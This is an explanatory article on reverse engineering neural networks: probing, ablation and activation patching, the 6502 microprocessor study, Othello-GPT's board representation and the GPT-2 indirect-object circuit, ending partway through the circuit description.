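# Experiment and Conceptual Analysis in Reverse Engineering Neural Networks

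## What it means to reverse engineer a trained network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on a long list of numbers, its weights. A training procedure sets the weights automatically, starting from random values and adjusting them over many examples to make the network's outputs less wrong. A programmer can use under a hundred lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects. Training then produces millions of weights that do the job, but no explanation of why they do it. Someone can read every weight and still not know what steps the network uses to tell a cat from a dog.

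Reverse engineering a network means working out those steps. The comparison comes from software, where a compiler turns readable source code into a binary file for a machine, and a reverse engineer works back from the binary to something a person can follow. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the field's usual name, mechanistic interpretability, to the researcher Chris Olah, who introduced it in 2020. They trace the comparison with binaries to a 2021 report from the AI company Anthropic. The comparison slightly understates the difficulty, because a person wrote the binary's source code using loops, subroutines and other ideas that humans find natural, while a trained network never had source code. A readable version of the network may therefore not exist, or may rest on ideas that no programmer would have thought of.

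*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and test the hypotheses. If a test fails, either the hypothesis or the choice of parts has to change. The paper defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. This definition is broad, and researchers disagree about how much understanding to aim for. The more ambitious want the whole algorithm, while the more pragmatic will settle for enough understanding to monitor or steer a model.

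### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks that researchers now take apart are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. This vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. The running vector, one for each position in the text, is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, its value at the end is just a sum:

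$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{start}} + \sum (\text{attention head outputs}) + \sum (\text{MLP outputs})$$

The sum matters to experimenters because it gives a clear meaning to "the contribution of this component": it is the term that the component adds. (Deleting a term also changes what every later component reads, so the effects of a deletion can spread.)

Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns positive weights, which sum to one, to that position and the earlier ones. It takes information from the residual streams at those positions, averages it using the weights, and adds the result to the current position's residual stream. For example, a head that puts nearly all its weight on the previous token copies information about each token to the next one.

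A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, consists of neurons and works on each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, applies a simple non-linear function (one common version replaces negative values with zero), multiplies a fixed output vector by the result, and adds the product to the stream. An activation is any number or vector that the network computes for a given input, whereas the weights stay the same for all inputs.

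At the last layer a matrix turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. To get the probability of each possible next token, the network exponentiates the logits and divides by their total, so for two tokens *a* and *b* with logits *z*:

$$z_a - z_b = \log \frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

Experimenters often measure this difference because it isolates how strongly the network favors one answer over a specific alternative from everything else that affects the probabilities.

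### Where hypotheses come from

Experiment-led work starts from measurements of a trained network, and interventions on it, and forms hypotheses from whatever turns up. Its main tools are these:

- A probe is a small model trained to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give the example of a probe that receives the activations for "The cat meows for dinner" and outputs determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun.
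- Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by putting zero or an average in its place, to find out what the network can no longer do.
- Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose a single vector from "The capital of France is", patched into "The capital of Italy is", changes the answer from Rome to Paris. Then that vector carried information that distinguishes the two cases.
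- A learned decomposition leaves the choice of parts to an algorithm. A popular kind is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The motive, as Sharkey and colleagues explain, is that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, and attention heads are no better behaved.

In concept-led work, researchers analyze the task, the data or the mathematics to derive what the network should contain, and then look for it. Some ask which algorithms could solve the task, given what a transformer can compute. Some study a toy model, a network small and artificial enough that they know what structure to expect. Others start from the data and derive what any good predictor of those data would have to keep track of. There are also formal accounts of explanation, chiefly causal abstraction, which set conditions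 under which an algorithm counts as a description of a network.

In science generally, "probing" can mean any kind of experiment, but in interpretability it usually means training a probe, and from here on the word has only that sense. Results from trained probes need careful interpretation. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that early probing methods often appeared to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones, which suggests that some of the methods' success came from the probe itself.

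Researchers call the two sides of this division bottom-up and top-down. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) describes bottom-up research as taking the network apart into small elements and working upward, and top-down research as mapping ideas chosen in advance onto the network's components. These labels overlap with experiment-led and concept-led but don't quite match them. For example, training a probe is a measurement, but somebody has to decide beforehand what the probe should predict, so Sharkey and colleagues class probes with the methods that begin from human concepts. The two ways of working differ in where the hypothesis comes from, and most tools can be used in either.

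Vilas and colleagues argue that bottom-up work depends on theory, though researchers have sometimes presented it as theory-free, because the experimenter still chooses which components to examine, at what level of detail, and which behaviours to count as a response. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, make the same argument about breaking networks into parts, which researchers often present as purely empirical but which depends on assumptions about what a good explanation looks like. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that in top-down work, candidate algorithms tend to come from ad hoc guessing, that for complex tasks it is often unclear how to write one down, and that a match between candidate and network doesn't guarantee that the network runs that algorithm.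 They also cite a result by Méloux and colleagues that one algorithm can fit several circuits and one circuit can fit several algorithms, so neither bottom-up nor top-down work is sure to reach a unique answer.

### A microprocessor under the neuroscientist's tools

Neuroscientists have had this argument for decades. In one of the best-known contributions, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard experimental methods of brain research to a video game chip. Engineers already know the chip's full design.

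The machine was the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The Atari games console used a virtually identical chip. An earlier project had stripped the casing off several chips with hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and reconstructed the wiring of 3,510 transistors, accurately enough to run Atari games in simulation. Jonas and Kording picked Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated them as three behaviours of one animal. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the chip just booted each one and ran for ten simulated seconds. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, covering the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and the experimenters could alter anything in it.

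To imitate brain lesions, they forced each transistor in turn permanently on and checked whether the system still drew the first frame of each game. The damage made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, stopped two games for 200, and stopped exactly one for 186. (These figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors in the last group implement simple, general functions, such as adding binary digits, so it is a mistake to label them Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors, as a familiar style of reasoning would. Whether one game needs such a function before its first frame reveals very little about what the function is.

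The other analyses went much the same way:

- A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as neurons in visual cortex respond to particular stimuli. Jonas and Kording knew that the five they displayed had no direct connection with that brightness.
- An algorithm for finding cell types sorted the transistors in one region into several classes. Some of these corresponded to real functions, such as holding a digital state, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor.
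- Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings. They were by-products of the computation.
- Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another, correctly found that the registers (small stores for numbers) affect the accumulator, where results collect. For Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.

The most promising result came from a method that compresses the activity of all the transistors into a few shared patterns. Jonas and Kording compared six such patterns with 25 signals of known purpose and found good matches for the chip's clock and for the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The chip does depend on both signals, and researchers would accept a similar finding about a brain as a discovery.

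An electrical engineer can describe the same chip in a paragraph. The chip fetches an instruction from memory. A decoder turns the instruction into signals that enable some parts and disable others, an arithmetic unit operates on numbers in the registers, and the result goes back to a register or to memory. Then the cycle repeats. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. The analyses recovered only fragments of this hierarchy.

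Jonas and Kording partly accept the objection that their test was rigged. They write that the lesions would have been far more meaningful if they had controlled which instructions the chip was executing, for instance by making it repeat a single arithmetic operation. The most obvious help would have been better theory, since anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* sketches how this might be done, by describing the function of each module separately and then using the wiring diagram to assemble the descriptions into a hierarchy that an engineer might accept. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, a perspective article in *Neuron*, argues more generally for precise hypotheses and careful task design, and against collecting neural data with behaviour as an afterthought.

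This is a good reply, but it depends on knowledge that brain researchers don't have. Engineers know about adders because they put them there. The Stanford piece concedes that nobody knows what the modules of a brain are, or whether it has a tidy hierarchy. Jonas and Kording add that guessing and testing may never converge if the true structure is too complex for a human to guess. So the study counts against gathering data without a hypothesis while the machine does many things at once, but not against experiment as such.

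A trained network falls between the chip and the brain, because researchers have the same total access that Jonas and Kording had but no design document to check their answers against. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, thinks networks are a better testing ground than a chip, partly because their units work more like neurons and partly because nobody knows the answer. An analyst who knows the answer may reach it without any help from the method. In place of a known answer, Lindsay proposes deriving a new experiment from the explanation and checking whether the prediction holds. Work on trained networks has already repeated one lesson of the pixel-tuned transistors, which is that how selectively a unit responds to one kind of input is a poor guide to how much the network's performance depends on that unit.

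### Marr's three levels

The lesion counts and the engineer's paragraph are descriptions at different levels. The standard vocabulary for these levels comes from the vision scientist David Marr, working with Tomaso Poggio. The task level, which Marr called "computational", covers which outputs the system should produce from which inputs, and why. The algorithm level covers how the system represents the inputs and the steps it takes to turn them into outputs. The implementation level covers the physical or software parts that carry out those steps.

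Sun and Toneva provide an example, though they built it for another purpose. The task is to decide whether a list of *n* numbers contains each of 1 to *n* exactly once. For *n* = 3, the list 3, 1, 2 passes and the list 1, 2, 2 fails. One algorithm sorts the list and compares it with 1, 2, 3. Another checks for duplicates, since a list of three numbers from 1 to 3 with no duplicates can't be missing any. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for this task, four based on sorting and two on counting. They hard-coded each as a transformer and generated 100 variants of it with different architectures and weights, giving 600 implementations. With *n* = 10, all 600 were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy alone would not distinguish those that sort from those that count.

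For a trained network, the two outer levels are easy to identify. The training objective suggests the task, and the weights are the implementation. Davies and Khakzar note that without further interpretation the middle level is trivial too, since the vectors are the representations and running the network is the algorithm. That description is true but explains nothing. The hard part is finding a description of the middle level that a person can follow and that matches what the network's parts do.

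Vilas and colleagues use factual recall as an example. The task is to complete a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as France, capital, Paris. A candidate algorithm raises the scores of attributes associated with France, with capitals, and with the two together, then outputs the attribute with the highest combined score. For the implementation, they propose MLP or attention layers that work as a memory, in which one set of vectors detects a pattern and a matching set supplies the associated information. Each level limits what can be true at the others, because an algorithm cannot explain the network if the architecture cannot run it. Skipping the algorithmic level can mislead researchers. They had located factual information in certain MLP layers, but intervening on those layers is not necessarily an effective way to edit the fact. According to the review *Multilevel Interpretability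 Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), much of the field's work has so far stayed at the level of implementation.

### Five questions to ask of a finding

Marr's levels sort explanations. They give less help with a single experimental result, such as an ablation that halves a network's accuracy, where the difficulty is to know how much has been learned. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate five questions that such results tend to run together:

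1. Is this the right object to study?
2. Does the network use the information?
3. What role does the component play?
4. How do the roles fit together?
5. What stays the same across networks and conditions?

The paper reports no new experiments. It draws the questions from mistakes that both neuroscientists and interpretability researchers have made, and cautions that every answer depends on how one measures. For instance, the result of activation patching can change depending on how the experimenter corrupts the input and which score they use to measure the effect.

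The right object to study might be a neuron, a direction in activation space, a circuit or a pattern across a whole population of units, and Hu and colleagues want researchers to treat the choice as a hypothesis. Transistors were the wrong object for explaining Donkey Kong. In the prefrontal cortex, information about a task can still be read from the population after discarding the neurons that respond selectively to it. But single units are sometimes the right choice, since researchers have found some in image networks that have an interpretable meaning and change the output when manipulated.

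The second question is there because a probe may recover information that plays no part in producing the behaviour.

Lesioning a chip's transistors can show which ones a game depends on, but not what those transistors do. Lesions are harder to interpret in brains and neural networks because, unlike the chip, they adjust to damage. When an experimenter briefly silences a certain song region in a zebra finch, the bird's singing breaks down at once because the sudden silencing disturbs other circuits downstream. If the same region is permanently destroyed, the song recovers. In language models, later components partly compensate for an ablated attention head, by an amount that varies from input to input. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a component supposedly performs, then predicting which later quantities should change under an intervention and which should not.

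An experiment on mice illustrates how one might get from the roles of parts to their organisation. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in both halves of a motor area show activity that predicts the movement. Each half might maintain this activity alone, or the two might depend on each other. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. It takes both results to suggest that the halves are partly redundant modules, either of which can restore the other.

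A researcher may have to start over after answering the last question. Studies of language models have found algorithms that stay fairly constant over training and across model sizes, even though the attention heads that carry them out change. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points can differ in their individual features but still match in the larger subspaces those features occupy. In that case, the individual feature was probably the wrong object to study.

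## Othello-GPT: finding a board position with probes

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other, and four discs start in the centre. A player must place each new disc so that it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then flip. One move can change the colour of discs several squares away, so knowing which moves are legal requires keeping track of the board.

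Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on records of Othello games and then looked for the board position in its activations. Each record is only a list of the squares played, in order. The vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four central ones, and the network's task was to predict the next token. The researchers did not give it the rules or any information about the board's layout, such as the fact that C4 is next to B4. The network, Othello-GPT, has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on a much smaller collection of championship games.

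In new games, the version trained on random games made an illegal top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain the low error rate. Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that opened at C5, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate on the full range of games was still 0.02%.

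Legal moves alone are weak evidence of an internal board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of Connect-4 on a grid with 1,000 rows, played until the grid is full. A program that always gives the seven columns equal probability makes a legal prediction in more than 99% of positions, yet it contains no information about the board. The same strategy would produce far more illegal moves in Othello, but settling whether the model has an internal board requires looking at its activations.

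### Fitting the probes

To fit a probe, the experimenter feeds part of a game to the network and records the 512 numbers in the residual stream after some layer, at the position of the latest move. An ordinary program replays the same moves by the rules and notes whether each square is black, white or empty. Many games yield many pairs of activations and labels. For one square, a linear probe is

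$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

where *x* is the activation vector and *W* has three rows of weights, one per label. Each row gives a weighted sum of the activations, and the softmax turns the three sums into probabilities, just as a language model does with its logits. Training adjusts *W* and leaves the network alone. Li and colleagues also fitted nonlinear probes, which have a hidden layer of neurons between the activations and the answer. They held back a fifth of the data and measured these error rates on it, from the best layer to the worst:

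| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7–28.9% | 25.4–26.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6–24.3% | 9.4–12.8% |
| Random games | 20.4–23.1% | 1.7–11.3% |

Always answering "empty" gives an error rate of 47%. Probes on the untrained network make fewer errors because even random weights preserve some information about which moves occurred, so the untrained network is the fairer baseline. Training the network lowered the linear probes' error rate by only a few percentage points, but it lowered the best nonlinear probe's error rate from 25.4% to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network has a nonlinear representation of the board.

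Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that a powerful enough nonlinear probe could extract the list of moves from the activations and compute the board itself. The probe's accuracy would then not show whether the network computes the board.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already devised a way to measure part of this problem. They were probing ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech. For comparison they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in ELMo could encode these invented tags, so a probe could learn them only by recognising individual words and memorising what went with each. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

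- A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points.
- A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5.
- With the hidden layer cut to 10 neurons, the scores were 97.2% and 80.6%, a selectivity of 16.6.

Judged by accuracy on the real task, the three are practically the same probe.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. This slightly overstates the evidence, because a control only rules out the shortcut it was designed to test. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests for a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success depends partly on where in the reasoning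 the state comes from, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat a control that shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, which position alone can't explain.

For Othello-GPT, the untrained network serves some of the purpose of a control task. The same nonlinear probe failed to recover the board from it, so the probe can't compute Othello positions from just any trace of the moves. But a trained network might store the moves in a form that is easier for the probe to use, and the probe could then still be doing part of the computation. A linear probe would be more convincing because it can compute so little by itself.

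### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got a linear probe to work on the same random-games network by changing only the labels. They labelled each square "mine", "yours" or empty instead of black, white or empty, where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move. Linear probes were about 75% accurate for colour and 99.6% accurate for the new labels. The best nonlinear probe for colour was 98.7% accurate.

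The disc on E5 shows why. It is black at the start of the game. After Black opens at C5, White is to move, so the disc is labelled "yours". White replies at C4, which flips D4 but not E5. The disc on E5 is still black, but Black is now to move, so its label changes to "mine".

Suppose the network stores the relative label as a number *m* along one direction in its activations, +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Suppose it also stores whose turn it is as a number *t*, +1 for Black and −1 for White. Over many games, an occupied E5 can be in any of four situations:

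| Disc on E5 | Player to move | *m* | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | −1 | −1 |
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 |
| White | White | +1 | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 |

A linear probe's score for black over white has the form

$$am + bt + c$$

and it must be positive in the first two rows and negative in the last two. Adding the scores in the first two rows gives 2*c*, so *c* must be positive. Adding those in the last two also gives 2*c*, so *c* must be negative. No choice of weights can satisfy both. The colour is the product of *m* and *t*, and a weighted sum can't multiply, though a hidden layer can. For the relative labels the probe just reads off *m*, by the same rule on every move.

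This also explains the 75% accuracy. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the occupied squares at random would be right about 76% of the time.

So the apparent nonlinearity came from the labels. Nanda and colleagues see this as an example of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". People describe a board by colour, but in relative terms the rule for a legal move is the same for both players: an empty square, then a line of "yours", then a "mine". A concept-led analysis of the task could have produced the relative labels before anyone trained a probe, although Nanda and colleagues call them sensible only in hindsight. They also found supporting evidence that doesn't depend on the probe's labels. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the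 opponent's, so each head switches between odd and even moves as the turn changes.

### Editing the board

A probe can show that the board is in the activations. To find out whether the network uses it, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the nonlinear probe reported a board *B′* that differed from the true one in a single square. The update was

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

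where *L* measures how far the probe's answer is from *B′* and *α* sets the size of the step. Fitting a probe uses the same kind of calculation, but there the probe's weights change and the activations stay fixed. One edit wasn't enough, because the next layer drew on information that the edit hadn't touched and partly restored the old disc. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit at each later layer.

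If the edited board *B′* had, say, eight legal moves, the researchers took the network's eight most probable moves and counted as errors the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. They ran 1,000 cases in which legal play could have produced the edited board and 1,000 in which it couldn't. With the best choice of layers, the average number of errors was 0.12 in the first group and 0.06 in the second. The network's predictions without the edit, scored against the same boards, averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors. The impossible boards are the more persuasive test because no training game contained them, so the network could not have relied on memorized moves.

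Nanda and colleagues edited the model's representation of the board using only vector addition. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream at every layer. This left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02 errors on average, compared with 2.73 without the edit. The edits must be made at several layers to change the model's predictions.

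Trying an edit that shouldn't work is a useful further check. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports such a check on a network trained on taxi routes. The experimenters replaced the direction for the taxi's current intersection with the direction for another, and in 93.0% of 200 cases the network then chose the move that led from the new intersection to the destination. It never chose that move without an edit, and it did so in only 8.0% of cases when the experimenters used directions for random intersections instead.

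A probe can decode information that a system doesn't use, and Hu and colleagues give examples from human vision and neural networks. Experimenters can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people will categorise the object. For neural networks, they cite Ravichander and colleagues (2021), who found that models can encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require, and Elazar and colleagues (2021), who found that a probe's accuracy doesn't necessarily track how much the property matters to the model's behaviour.

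Othello-GPT has a milder version of the same gap. If the network always computed the board before the moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues used their probes to find the first layer with all 64 squares right. They also applied the network's final scoring matrix to the residual stream after each layer to find the first layer where the legal moves ranked highest. From about move 30 onward, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common as the game went on. It still happened when they required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that made the legal moves legal.

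Editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still worked, with an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one circuit for predicting legal moves. Late in a game most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be legal, so a cruder test may be enough. The edits show that the represented board affects the prediction, but not that every correct prediction depends on it.

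### A board built from local rules

A person would find the current position by replaying the game one move at a time. Othello-GPT can't do that, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has 8 layers.

Empty squares are easy to track because a filled square never becomes empty again. Attention heads in the first layer copy the list of played squares to later positions. Nanda and colleagues found that accuracy at distinguishing empty from occupied squares rose from 76.8% before these heads to 98.9% after them.

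Ownership is harder to compute. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, gives evidence that the network computes it with many separate rules, each confined to a small part of the board. One rule is roughly that if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". This is often right, but it is wrong if B4 or C4 was "mine" all along, and later layers then have to correct the result. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, describes a more exact kind of rule, which applies when a given number of "mine" discs must flip in a given direction before the line reaches a "yours".

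The model also uses local rules to compute legal moves from its representation of the board. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make some move legal. The interim report found near-perfect detectors for 75.2% of these patterns in three of the later layers, counting only neurons that each serve a single move.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. For each neuron they fitted a small decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the board that ends in a predicted activation. In one layer, the trees explained over 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. To test these descriptions of the neurons, they took a move that two different patterns could make legal, ablated the neurons for one pattern, and compared positions containing only that pattern with positions containing only the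 other. With squares near the centre excluded, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first group and 0.76% of the second.

A tenfold difference is good evidence that the descriptions identify the right neurons. But in about two thirds of the first group, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other mechanisms must also support it. Singh and colleagues accept this and add that their trees miss circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next.

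Whether a collection of rules counts as an algorithm is partly a matter of taste. The interim report's best guess is that Othello-GPT uses "a bag of independent heuristics", though it doesn't rule out a succinct algorithm alongside them. One reader objected in the comments that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also runs a long series of local checks, which would look like a mass of unrelated rules if done in parallel. The reader argued that if a short description could generate the whole list, the list might still be a crisp algorithm. That seems fair for the patterns that make moves legal, which all follow from one sentence of the rulebook. It is less convincing for a rule that fires by mistake and depends on later layers to correct the error.

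### How much of the game the network has learned

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Othello-GPT as a network that has learned a hidden model of the rules and the board. Tests of coherence give this mixed support. Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network allows the same continuations after two openings that reach the same position, and whether it distinguishes different positions by at least one continuation. The random-games network did well on both tests, but the championship network failed to match most pairs of openings that led to the same board. Vafa and colleagues also replaced some of each network's moves with other legal ones. The random-games network kept playing almost perfectly, while the championship network failed at once.

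A network can fail in this way even when probes on it score well. In the same paper, linear probes on transformers trained on taxi routes found the current intersection more than 90% of the time. But the street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the routes these networks produced contained physically impossible streets.

A harder test is whether a network uses the board when it learns a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, assigned every Othello board a random 0 or 1, trained networks on small samples of games labelled this way, and examined how they generalised. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position, and should often give different answers for different positions. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703 on the first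 measure and 0.624 on the second. One that started from scratch scored 0.708 and 0.843, so learning Othello first brought no benefit on either measure.

The networks tended to treat boards alike if they had the same legal next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to output the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the same legal next moves as the true one.

This is less damaging than it first looks, because the test used newly trained networks whose top prediction was legal only about 90% of the time, compared with 99.99% for the original. A random label for each complete board is also hard to learn from 64 separately represented squares, so a network could fail the test and still represent the board accurately.

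The result does expose a limit of the editing experiments, which counted an edit as successful if the network then predicted the right legal moves. A network that represented only enough of the board to predict those moves would pass. Li and colleagues' original claim that the representation is nonlinear has not held up, but their claim that the network uses the board has, in a narrower form. The network works out the state of the squares using local rules, and the edits confirm only that it uses them to choose the next legal move.

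In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested what happens when the same moves can produce two different boards. They trained each network on a mix of ordinary Othello and a variant. In one variant, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line flip, and the network trained on it used largely the same representation for both games. Directions from probes trained on ordinary Othello could edit the network's representation of the variant's board almost as well as directions from probes trained on the variant.

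In another variant, trapped discs disappear from the board. Few games stay legal under both these rules and the ordinary ones for long, and the training data would contain almost none that do so beyond about move 12. When Chawla and colleagues gave the network longer games of this kind, a middle-layer probe for the ordinary board was still about 99% accurate, but the probe for the variant's board was only 67% accurate. The network had stopped keeping track of the variant's board, which was almost never needed in training. Adding a direction for the variant game at an early layer raised the variant probe's accuracy to 77%.

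## Indirect objects in GPT-2: finding a circuit by intervention

The experiments on Othello-GPT mostly concerned what a network represents. Experimenters can also start from a behaviour and search for the components that produce it. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues did this with GPT-2 small, an ordinary language model from OpenAI with 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

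The model had to predict the last word of a sentence about two people. For example, it should add "Mary" to the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". John is the subject of the second clause and Mary is its indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues generated the sentences from 15 templates, with the two names in either order. They chose the task partly because a short algorithm solves it: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left. The work was led by experiment, but they had a candidate algorithm before their first measurement.

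### Measuring the effect of a patch

The basic measure is the difference between the logits of the two names:

$$d = z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}}$$

Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's average *d* was 3.56, meaning the right name was about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name was the more probable of the two 99.3% of the time. But its average probability was only 49%, because many other words could come next, and *d* depends only on the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) scores the model on whether it produces the expected word, and reports 79.7% accuracy.

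For activation patching, the experimenter pairs this clean prompt with a corrupted one that lacks the information of interest, copies one activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, and measures *d* again. To compare results across prompts, it helps to normalise the score:

$$r = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the patch did not change *d*, and a score of 0 means that it lowered *d* as much as corrupting the whole prompt does. Suppose *d* is 3.5 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one. If patching one head lowers *d* to 2.0, then *r* is 1.5/3.0, or 0.5, so the patch caused half of the drop that corrupting the whole prompt causes. If patching a different head raises *d* to 3.8, then *r* is 1.1, and that head had been pushing the output away from the right answer.

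Experimenters can also patch in the other direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one, to find out whether an activation is enough to restore the answer. The two directions can give different results. If two heads do the same job and either is enough, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring either one brings the answer back.

The choice of corrupted prompt also contains a hypothesis. Wang and colleagues kept the template but used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". If their corrupted prompts had repeated a name, patching would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice, and a head that detects repetition could have looked irrelevant.

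Ordinary patching has another weakness, which is that a head may affect the answer directly or only through later heads that read its output. Wang and colleagues separated these effects with a method they called path patching:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record the output of every head.
2. Run the clean prompt again with one head's output from the corrupted run, holding all the other heads at their clean values. The MLPs recompute as usual.
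3. Record what arrives at a chosen receiver, such as the final residual stream or one input of a later head.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, give the receiver that recorded input, and let everything after it respond.

### The circuit

The circuit that Wang and colleagues arrived at has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. In the order in which information flows through the example sentence, they are:

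| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | At "went", copy information about the word before it, the first "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record where it was |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went", which also gives the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer later heads away from John (S stands for subject) |
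| Name mover heads | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise the score of that name |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | At "to", lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found these classes in nearly the reverse order, working back from the output. Path patching to the final residual stream identified three heads that favor the right answer, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero). On average, they put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". The researchers guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, they used the heads' weights to calculate what each would output if it attended to only one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

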